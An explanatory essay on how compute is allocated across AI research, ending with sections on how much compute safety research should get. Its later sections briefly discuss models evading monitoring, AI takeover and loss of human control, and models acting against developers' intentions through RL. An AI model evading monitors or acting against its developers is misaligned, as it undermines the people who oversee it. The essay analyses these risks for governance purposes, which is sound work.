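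The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 can't have caused the diversity of AI research to stop rising, because that happened three years earlier. The success of deep learning is a more likely cause. The study ends too early to show what happened once companies began to plan around scaling laws.

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on every measure. The difference is less clear between individual organisations. The team ran 18 versions of a statistical model that adjusted for how much each organisation published. The difference between companies and other organisations was statistically significant in only five versions, though companies were less diverse in all five. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the least diverse organisations in the data,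 along with Google and Microsoft, so the pattern isn't simply a divide between companies and universities. These rankings are very uncertain.

Newer studies find that language models have taken over much of the field. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers about large language models rose from a low, nearly flat level before 2022 to about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on most specialised tasks stayed about the same, so their share fell. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which tracks 150 topics, also suggests that deep learning may be overshadowing other topics.

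Computer science seems unusual in this respect. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022, while computer science has been concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. The study also shows that such measures can easily mislead. Most of an apparent large decline in the diversity of health research after 2022 disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases that appear in many papers regardless of subject.

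Topic labels have a similar weakness. A linguist who used to study grammar with a specialised program may now study it with a language model, and a topic count could record this as a move from grammar to language models. The tools used in AI research have clearly become more alike, but it is harder to tell how much the research questions have.

### The gap between companies and universities

Researchers can work only on questions they can answer with the chips they have, and universities have far fewer chips than companies. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues examined 650 notable AI models. Academic labs' share of the models that used the most compute for their time (the top quarter) fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies made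 16 by themselves and universities made one.

The team also studied 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Research groups with a member from industry reported hardware about five times as powerful as other groups did, and around 30% of the groups with an industry member had better hardware than the best-equipped academic group.

Academics have partly moved to other topics. In the 25 largest areas of machine learning, a 10% increase in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" was associated with a fall of about 1.7% in the share of papers by purely academic teams. This figure may overstate how much a lack of chips forces academics out. As Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, academics often prefer new questions to small improvements in a well-explored area, and many of these new questions don't need much compute.

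Other researchers study models that companies release. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. This approach can be very productive, since the company has already paid for the training. But it also lets companies influence what universities study through their choice of what to release.

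More recent figures show that universities and smaller companies have gained better hardware but have not closed the gap. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among those that gave enough detail, the peak speed of the typical paper's largest hardware setup rose almost 14-fold, to about that of four Nvidia A100 chips, a model introduced in 2020. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) likewise found that accepted papers typically used four GPUs.

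If OpenAI used half of its estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, and split that half equally among its roughly 300 projects, each project would have had about 2,800, more than 2,000 times the hardware used for a typical conference paper.

Even so, the amount of hardware behind a paper hardly predicts how often other researchers cite it. According to Chen and colleagues, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability between 2020 and 2023, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

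This is encouraging for researchers with few chips, but it is weak evidence about whether they can advance the frontier. Only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and the number of chips, and none of the figures show how long anyone used them. The citation comparison is also between papers on the same topic in the same year, so it would miss the effect if compute mainly helps a whole topic, such as language-model agents, attract attention.

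### Sharing scarce chips

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that develops open models such as OLMo 3, has far more compute than most universities. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026) describes how about 150 researchers share its several thousand chips. At any moment, they request two to three times as many chips as the institute has.

Its old scheduler, the software that decides which job runs next, let researchers label their jobs by priority and protect some of them from interruption. Researchers gave up nothing by choosing high priority, so eventually every job that ran was marked as high priority. Some researchers also started jobs that did nothing, to hold chips they might need later to fix a problem. Each person was acting sensibly, because anyone who gave up a chip might wait hours for another.

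Ai2 tried giving important projects their own chips, but the chips sat idle whenever a team wasn't ready to run anything. It then switched to budgets of chip time. Managers divide the time among programmes, and each programme divides its share among projects. If a programme gets 70% of a cluster's time and gives one project half of its share, that project is entitled to 35% of the cluster's time. Each project can use its time when needed, and others can use the chips in between.

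Protected time now counts against researchers' budgets, so holding an idle chip uses up time they could have spent on experiments. The scheduler protects each job only for a guaranteed minimum running time, after which it may interrupt the job to let another one run.

*Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a summary of the results on the Korean AI developer forum *PyTorchKR*, reports that teams in a 30-day trial received 98% of the chip time they were due, and the worst-served of 15 allocations received 90%. Before the change, one in ten debugging jobs waited two hours or more to start. Afterwards, one in ten waited 30 seconds or more. The chips remained busy for 98% of available time. However, researchers who work interactively now have at most eight hours of protection, and large jobs sometimes wait because the free chips are scattered.

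These figures measure whether teams got the time managers had promised them, but not whether managers promised it to the right teams. Ai2 argues that nobody can forecast how much compute a project will need, because that depends on experiments no one has done yet. But it says leaders, like investors, can decide in advance how much each line of research matters to them.

The system falls between the two methods that Luan contrasted at Google and OpenAI. Leaders can concentrate compute on one large project, as OpenAI does, but a small team with 2% of the time can use it without seeking approval for each experiment. A team with an unusual idea therefore doesn't have to argue for it again every month. Runway, which makes video-generation models, uses a similar compromise. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes guaranteed quotas for each team and a shared queue through which others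 can use idle chips until their owners need them. Runway's chip utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points.

Better scheduling cannot remove the limit on the size of a training run. A month on Ai2's largest cluster, which has 1,024 chips, would give a single project about 9 × 10^23 operations, assuming H100s at 35% utilisation. That is less than a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. A group in this position will usually learn more from questions it can settle with small models, or from studying models others have trained, than from a poor imitation of a frontier run.

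### What public computing programmes choose

Governments have begun to lend researchers larger computers. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, with computing time from federal agencies and technology companies. Researchers apply with a short proposal that names the resources they need. The pilot's first call favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so the programme chose projects by subject as well as scientific promise.

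EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, asks expert reviewers to judge large scientific proposals on their excellence, likely impact and quality of planning. In 2025 it added routes for companies, with a quicker check for small requests. Applicants for the largest scientific allocations must also show that their code runs efficiently on the machine. This prevents waste, but it brings the hardware lottery into public funding, because a method that runs poorly on existing chips will look like a poor use of them.

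A public programme that ranked projects by expected gain in capability would mostly copy what companies already do, with much less compute. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving computing time to work that companies are likely to neglect. Examples include examining large models, building open models for uses that offer little profit, such as rare languages and neglected diseases, and exploring high-risk ideas that combine several fields. On this approach, a proposal's value depends partly on whether others would do the work, which can't be learned from a scaling trend.

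### Companies that bet on other methods

Investors have also funded a few companies to pursue approaches other than scaling. Sutskever said in 2025 that SSI would investigate some promising ideas about how models generalise from what they have learned, to see whether they were right. He chooses ideas partly by whether they seem simple, beautiful and correctly inspired by the brain. He told Patel that a researcher needs this kind of belief in an idea when experiments go badly, because the idea may be good and the failure may come from a bug in the code.

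The same belief would also keep a researcher working on a bad idea. A small company has to rely on it more than a large one because it lacks the resources to test everything, but outsiders can't check whether the belief is right. Sutskever reported "quite good progress" over the previous year and declined to describe the ideas behind it. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years, so a lack of public results after a year or two is weak evidence about whether the ideas work.

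Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He thinks models that predict text will never understand the physical world well enough, and wants to build "world models" that learn from video and other sensor data and predict what happens next. Meta released one such model from his research programme, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen.

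That result is real but modest compared with what language models did in the same period, and it took a very large dataset. LeCun, like Sutton's company Oak Lab, is betting mainly against scaling language models, and much less against scaling in general.

### What researchers believe and where the money goes

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, of whom 67% worked or studied at universities and 53% were in North America. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

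The funding figures seem to support the opposite view. SSI and AMI Labs have together raised about $4 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Investing in scaling is compatible with doubting that it will produce general intelligence. A company only has to believe that the next model will earn more than it costs. Frontier companies also use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs, including developing new methods. And a respondent could expect current approaches to fall short and still consider a larger model the best use of the next thousand chips.

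The survey has limits. Its respondents chose to take part, and academics, who have little compute, may be more inclined than company researchers to doubt that compute is the answer. People also disagree about what counts as general intelligence and whether reasoning models trained with RL are a "current approach". The respondents answered before most of the recent rise in METR's time horizons, and some may have changed their minds since.

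### Evidence or herding?

If one method works much better than the others, most researchers should use it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery double-edged for this reason. It can delay ideas that don't fit current chips, but it also speeds up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that do. AI would probably have progressed more slowly if a third of its researchers had been kept on logical rule systems after 2012 for the sake of diversity.

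However, a field can concentrate too much even if everyone is right about which method is best. Suppose ten labs each choose between two lines of research. A discovery in the popular line is worth 100 and one in the other is worth 40. Each lab has a 30% chance of making the discovery in its line, and if several labs in the same line succeed, the reward goes to one of them at random.

| Labs on the popular line | Labs on the other line | Expected value of the discoveries |
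|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 97 |
| 9 | 1 | 108 |
| 6 | 4 | 119 |

Six labs on the popular line and four on the other would give the best combined result. But if the labs choose for themselves, nine will end up on the popular line. Each of the nine can expect about 10.7, while one that moved to the other line would have to share the smaller prize and expect only 10.2. The labs crowd together because each ignores how little a ninth lab adds to what the other eight would find anyway, even though none of them is following fashion or misreading the evidence. Klinger and colleagues review several economic models with similar results, including one in which firms race towards discoveries that pay off soon and neglect others that would be worth more in the long run.

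Evidence that transformers are the best method doesn't settle how many people should work on them, and a count of topics can't show whether too many or too few do. Watching how researchers respond to results would provide better evidence. An unusual method that does well in a small test should attract as much further compute as a familiar method with an equally good result if researchers follow the evidence, and less if they are herding.

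Researchers could also make tests fairer by putting the same effort into tuning and coding a popular method and an unpopular one, then reporting how many operations and chip-hours each used. A method that needed more of both would be the worse method, but if it needed fewer operations and more chip-hours, it might be worth developing better software for it, or even a different chip.

Public programmes could run the most direct experiment. They usually receive more good proposals than they can support, and reviewers find it hard to rank those near the cutoff. A programme could give compute to a random selection of those proposals and follow all of them for several years, whether or not they received it. If the unconventional projects that received compute produced as much as the conventional ones that did, reviewers who had been rejecting unconventional projects would have good reason to fund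 more.

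## How much computing power should go to safety research?

Safety research, which aims to make AI models less likely to cause harm, competes for the same chips as research on new capabilities. Scaling trends can't show how many chips safety research should get, because they relate compute to capability and don't measure danger. To decide, a planner would need to know how much danger each gain in capability adds and how much of that danger safety research removes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

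A trend is more useful for judging how soon the research is needed. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects models to gain further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted for 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the capabilities will be. A safety team could use the forecast to set a deadline, but would still have to decide what to prepare for and how many chips it needs.

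### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received close to 20%. Executives reviewed compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less, then routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources may have had grievances, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The evidence that the team was short of chips is fairly good, although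 nobody has published how many it got.

The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. And it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If that was the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI had at the end of that year, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full with the equivalent of 20,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 1.7 million it had two years later.

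According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. A safety team may depend on such a person more than other teams do. When executives rank hundreds of projects, researchers can show them a curve of how much a new training method lowers the loss, but they have no equivalent curve for a method of controlling systems that don't exist yet.

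Other proposed and reported shares vary widely. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also cites an Anthropic figure of about 6% of research compute for safety in one week of 2026. The two aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of budgets rather than compute and includes work on ethical use.

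### Disclosing and capping compute

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed ways to make such shares public and to change them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks companies to report regularly how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would check that each report was accurate and covered all of the company's compute. People could then compare a pledge like OpenAI's with a public record.

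Lifland wants these disclosures mainly to support "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. He argues that delaying only training runs would work badly, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that starts a year late would get three times as much from the same chips, and capability could jump as soon as the run went ahead. He therefore prefers to limit the compute used for research as well.

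*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In its example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19%. The share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, while monitoring for misuse and research unrelated to capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%. Customers get about 70% of the compute taken from capabilities research. Safety research gets at most 16%, since it is only part of the research unrelated to capabilities. This reallocation would slow capabilities progress far more than it would expand safety research.

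Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to agree on more durable rules. They published quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they aren't very confident in any single detail.

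A cap also requires a definition of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it makes them safer too. This covers experiments on methods and data, training stronger models, and using AI systems inside the company to help with either. They acknowledge that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

Instruction tuning shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from capabilities research. Researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, helped develop it, but it also made models much more useful as products. Larsen and Dean's definition would count it as capabilities research, so safety researchers would have to compete for computing power under the cap. A looser definition would exempt their work, but also some work that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's 6% could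 rise or fall considerably under a different definition, even if its researchers kept doing the same work.

### Should customers or capabilities research give up the compute?

Gan, an economist, asks which use of compute should shrink if a company does more safety research. In his model, the company initially uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts, and its total compute doubles every six months.

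The speed of capabilities research grows with the square root of its compute, so halving its share of compute slows it to about 71% of its former pace at any given date and level of capability. The company finishes after 22.1 months, 4.1 months later than it otherwise would. The delay would be 7.5 months if total compute didn't grow. It is shorter with growth because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

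By the same formula, cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to Larsen and Dean's 15% would stretch 18 months to about 27. That nine-month delay is close to their rough estimate of a year, although both calculations are simplified.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the total danger over the period. Some of the danger comes from each month spent with a model of a given capability, and some from each gain in capability. Slower progress increases the first kind, because the company spends longer at each level, and leaves the second unchanged. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same percentage.

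In the model, half of safety research needs no dedicated compute, such as studying AI systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%, but the extra knowledge gained reduces the danger after 18 months by about 43%.

Cutting customers' share from 45% to 35.2% would free up all of that extra compute. Gan calculates that customers would lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, and he uses that loss as the limit in his main comparisons.

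If customers give up the compute, every new capability still arrives on time. If capabilities research gives it up, safety researchers have longer to learn before each advance, so the same amount of compute reduces the danger by 25% more. But customers then wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute, since the model assumes that capabilities research ends when AI reaches the final level, which frees its chips. Gan compares the two sources by how much they reduce danger for each unit of service that customers lose:

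| Source of the extra safety compute | Service lost per unit of compute share moved | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capabilities research, if its chips can later serve customers | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capabilities research, if its chips can't later serve customers | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Customers are therefore the better source of compute for safety research if they will get more than 63.5% of the total once capabilities research ends. Their share will be 95% if all the freed chips can serve them. If none can, it will stay at 45%, and capabilities research should give up some compute too.

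When a company already uses most of its compute for research, the better source of compute for safety work changes from customers to capabilities research. Slowing capabilities research then loses less time, and customers have little compute to spare. Gan puts this threshold at a research share of about 64%, and he reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. On that reading, capabilities research is the better source at Anthropic even if customers could later use all of its chips. But some of the 73% presumably wasn't capabilities research, so Anthropic may be closer to the threshold than that figure suggests.

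If the company takes the computing power for safety research from serving customers, and does more of the research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. With a starting probability of 25%, it falls to 14%. H falls by nearly half in both cases. Early research helps more because its results protect against all the danger that follows. Letting the company cut capabilities research as well would lower these probabilities by less than one more percentage point.

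These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions, the most important of which are judgements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the effectiveness of safety research, which Gan set so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as effective as Gan assumed, taking compute from capabilities research would reduce the danger less than taking it from customers, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models and learn little in the extra time.

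Gan also finds that the length of the 18-month period hardly affects which source is cheaper, though that length is the part of his model that a scaling trend could best help to estimate. The effectiveness of safety research matters much more, and it can't be estimated from any capability trend.

### A limit based on loss

Pachocki proposes using the loss trend to decide when developers should stop. Each company would commit not to go below a certain perplexity (another way of expressing loss) until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He would combine perplexity with other measurements. A company held back by this limit would have a strong reason to give safety research more compute, since reaching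 the milestone would let it continue.

Companies would have to measure loss in the same way before they could share a limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their losses per token would be 1.0 and 0.8, although they predict the passage equally well. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct.

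Kaplan praised Pachocki for publishing the data and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from RL, so, as 凤凰网 explains, a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A company could also make its reported loss worse without weakening its model. Finally, a limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to do more RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

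Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Lifland expects the same build-up of methods if training runs are delayed.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that the company's pre-training loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed much of the progress in reasoning models during those years.

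In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Ivanov estimated that, if that pattern held elsewhere, progress under a limit would continue at about 52% of its usual speed, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

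The developers of those 19 models were free to improve pre-training. Under a limit, they would probably have moved people and chips to RL, so progress might have been faster than 52%. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' models. But he found similar results whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which partly addresses Ord's worry that OpenAI's curve reflects a greater emphasis on code in training.

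Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability would cover the gains from RL. The ability to evade monitoring is closer to the danger that safety researchers are trying to reduce, so tracking it could help show whether their work is keeping up.

### Can a company afford to slow down?

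A company that moves compute from capabilities to safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

Governments have a similar worry about other countries. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow AI research because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That compute lead is worth several years, while the US lead in research is only a few months, and China could erase much of the research lead by stealing models or copying methods.

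Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Slowing down might also prevent accidents that delay research. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

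Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or export controls on chips might stop working. In either case the 3.5-fold advantage could shrink quickly.

The argument is also much stronger for a country than for a single company. Anthropic's closest rivals include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which by Epoch AI's estimates had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would have no ninefold advantage over them. Parrack's figures therefore support a rule covering all American developers, but they do little to weaken Anthropic's objection to acting alone.

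### Ranking safety topics by importance and tractability

A funder can also start by asking which problems more money would help to solve. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate topics from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. Each expert rated only topics in their own areas, scoring from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements. The statement for importance was that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement for tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

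The team ranked the topics by multiplying their two average scores. "Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", the study of which abilities appear as models grow, came first with 21.25 out of 25. So the experts who rated it thought that better forecasts of capability would themselves help prevent harm. Tests for dangerous capabilities also did well, and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70.

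Multiplying the scores favours problems that a small grant can help with. Eight topics rated as highly important scored poorly on tractability, including some ways to secure AI systems against attack and to understand how models reason internally. A funder who followed only the combined ranking would neglect these topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they need larger programmes lasting several years.

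The ranking is fragile because few people rated each topic. Only three experts rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have come third. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents on each scale, so its score is more reliable. The team recruited many respondents by inviting people who had written important papers on each topic, and these people may overrate their own fields.

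The survey closed in March 2025, before most of the recent progress in AI agents, so the experts might rank the topics differently now. Its results also can't show how much a company should spend on safety research in total, because its questions covered only the next $10 million. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026, that would pay for a little over two hours of the company's compute.

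A company could repeat the survey with larger amounts, asking experts what each topic could achieve with $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion of compute. It could then fund some topics at different levels and compare the results with the experts' predictions. If safety research could use $1 billion of compute well, the company would have a reason to give it chips now assigned to capabilities. If a shortage of skilled people is holding a topic back, the company would need to hire first.
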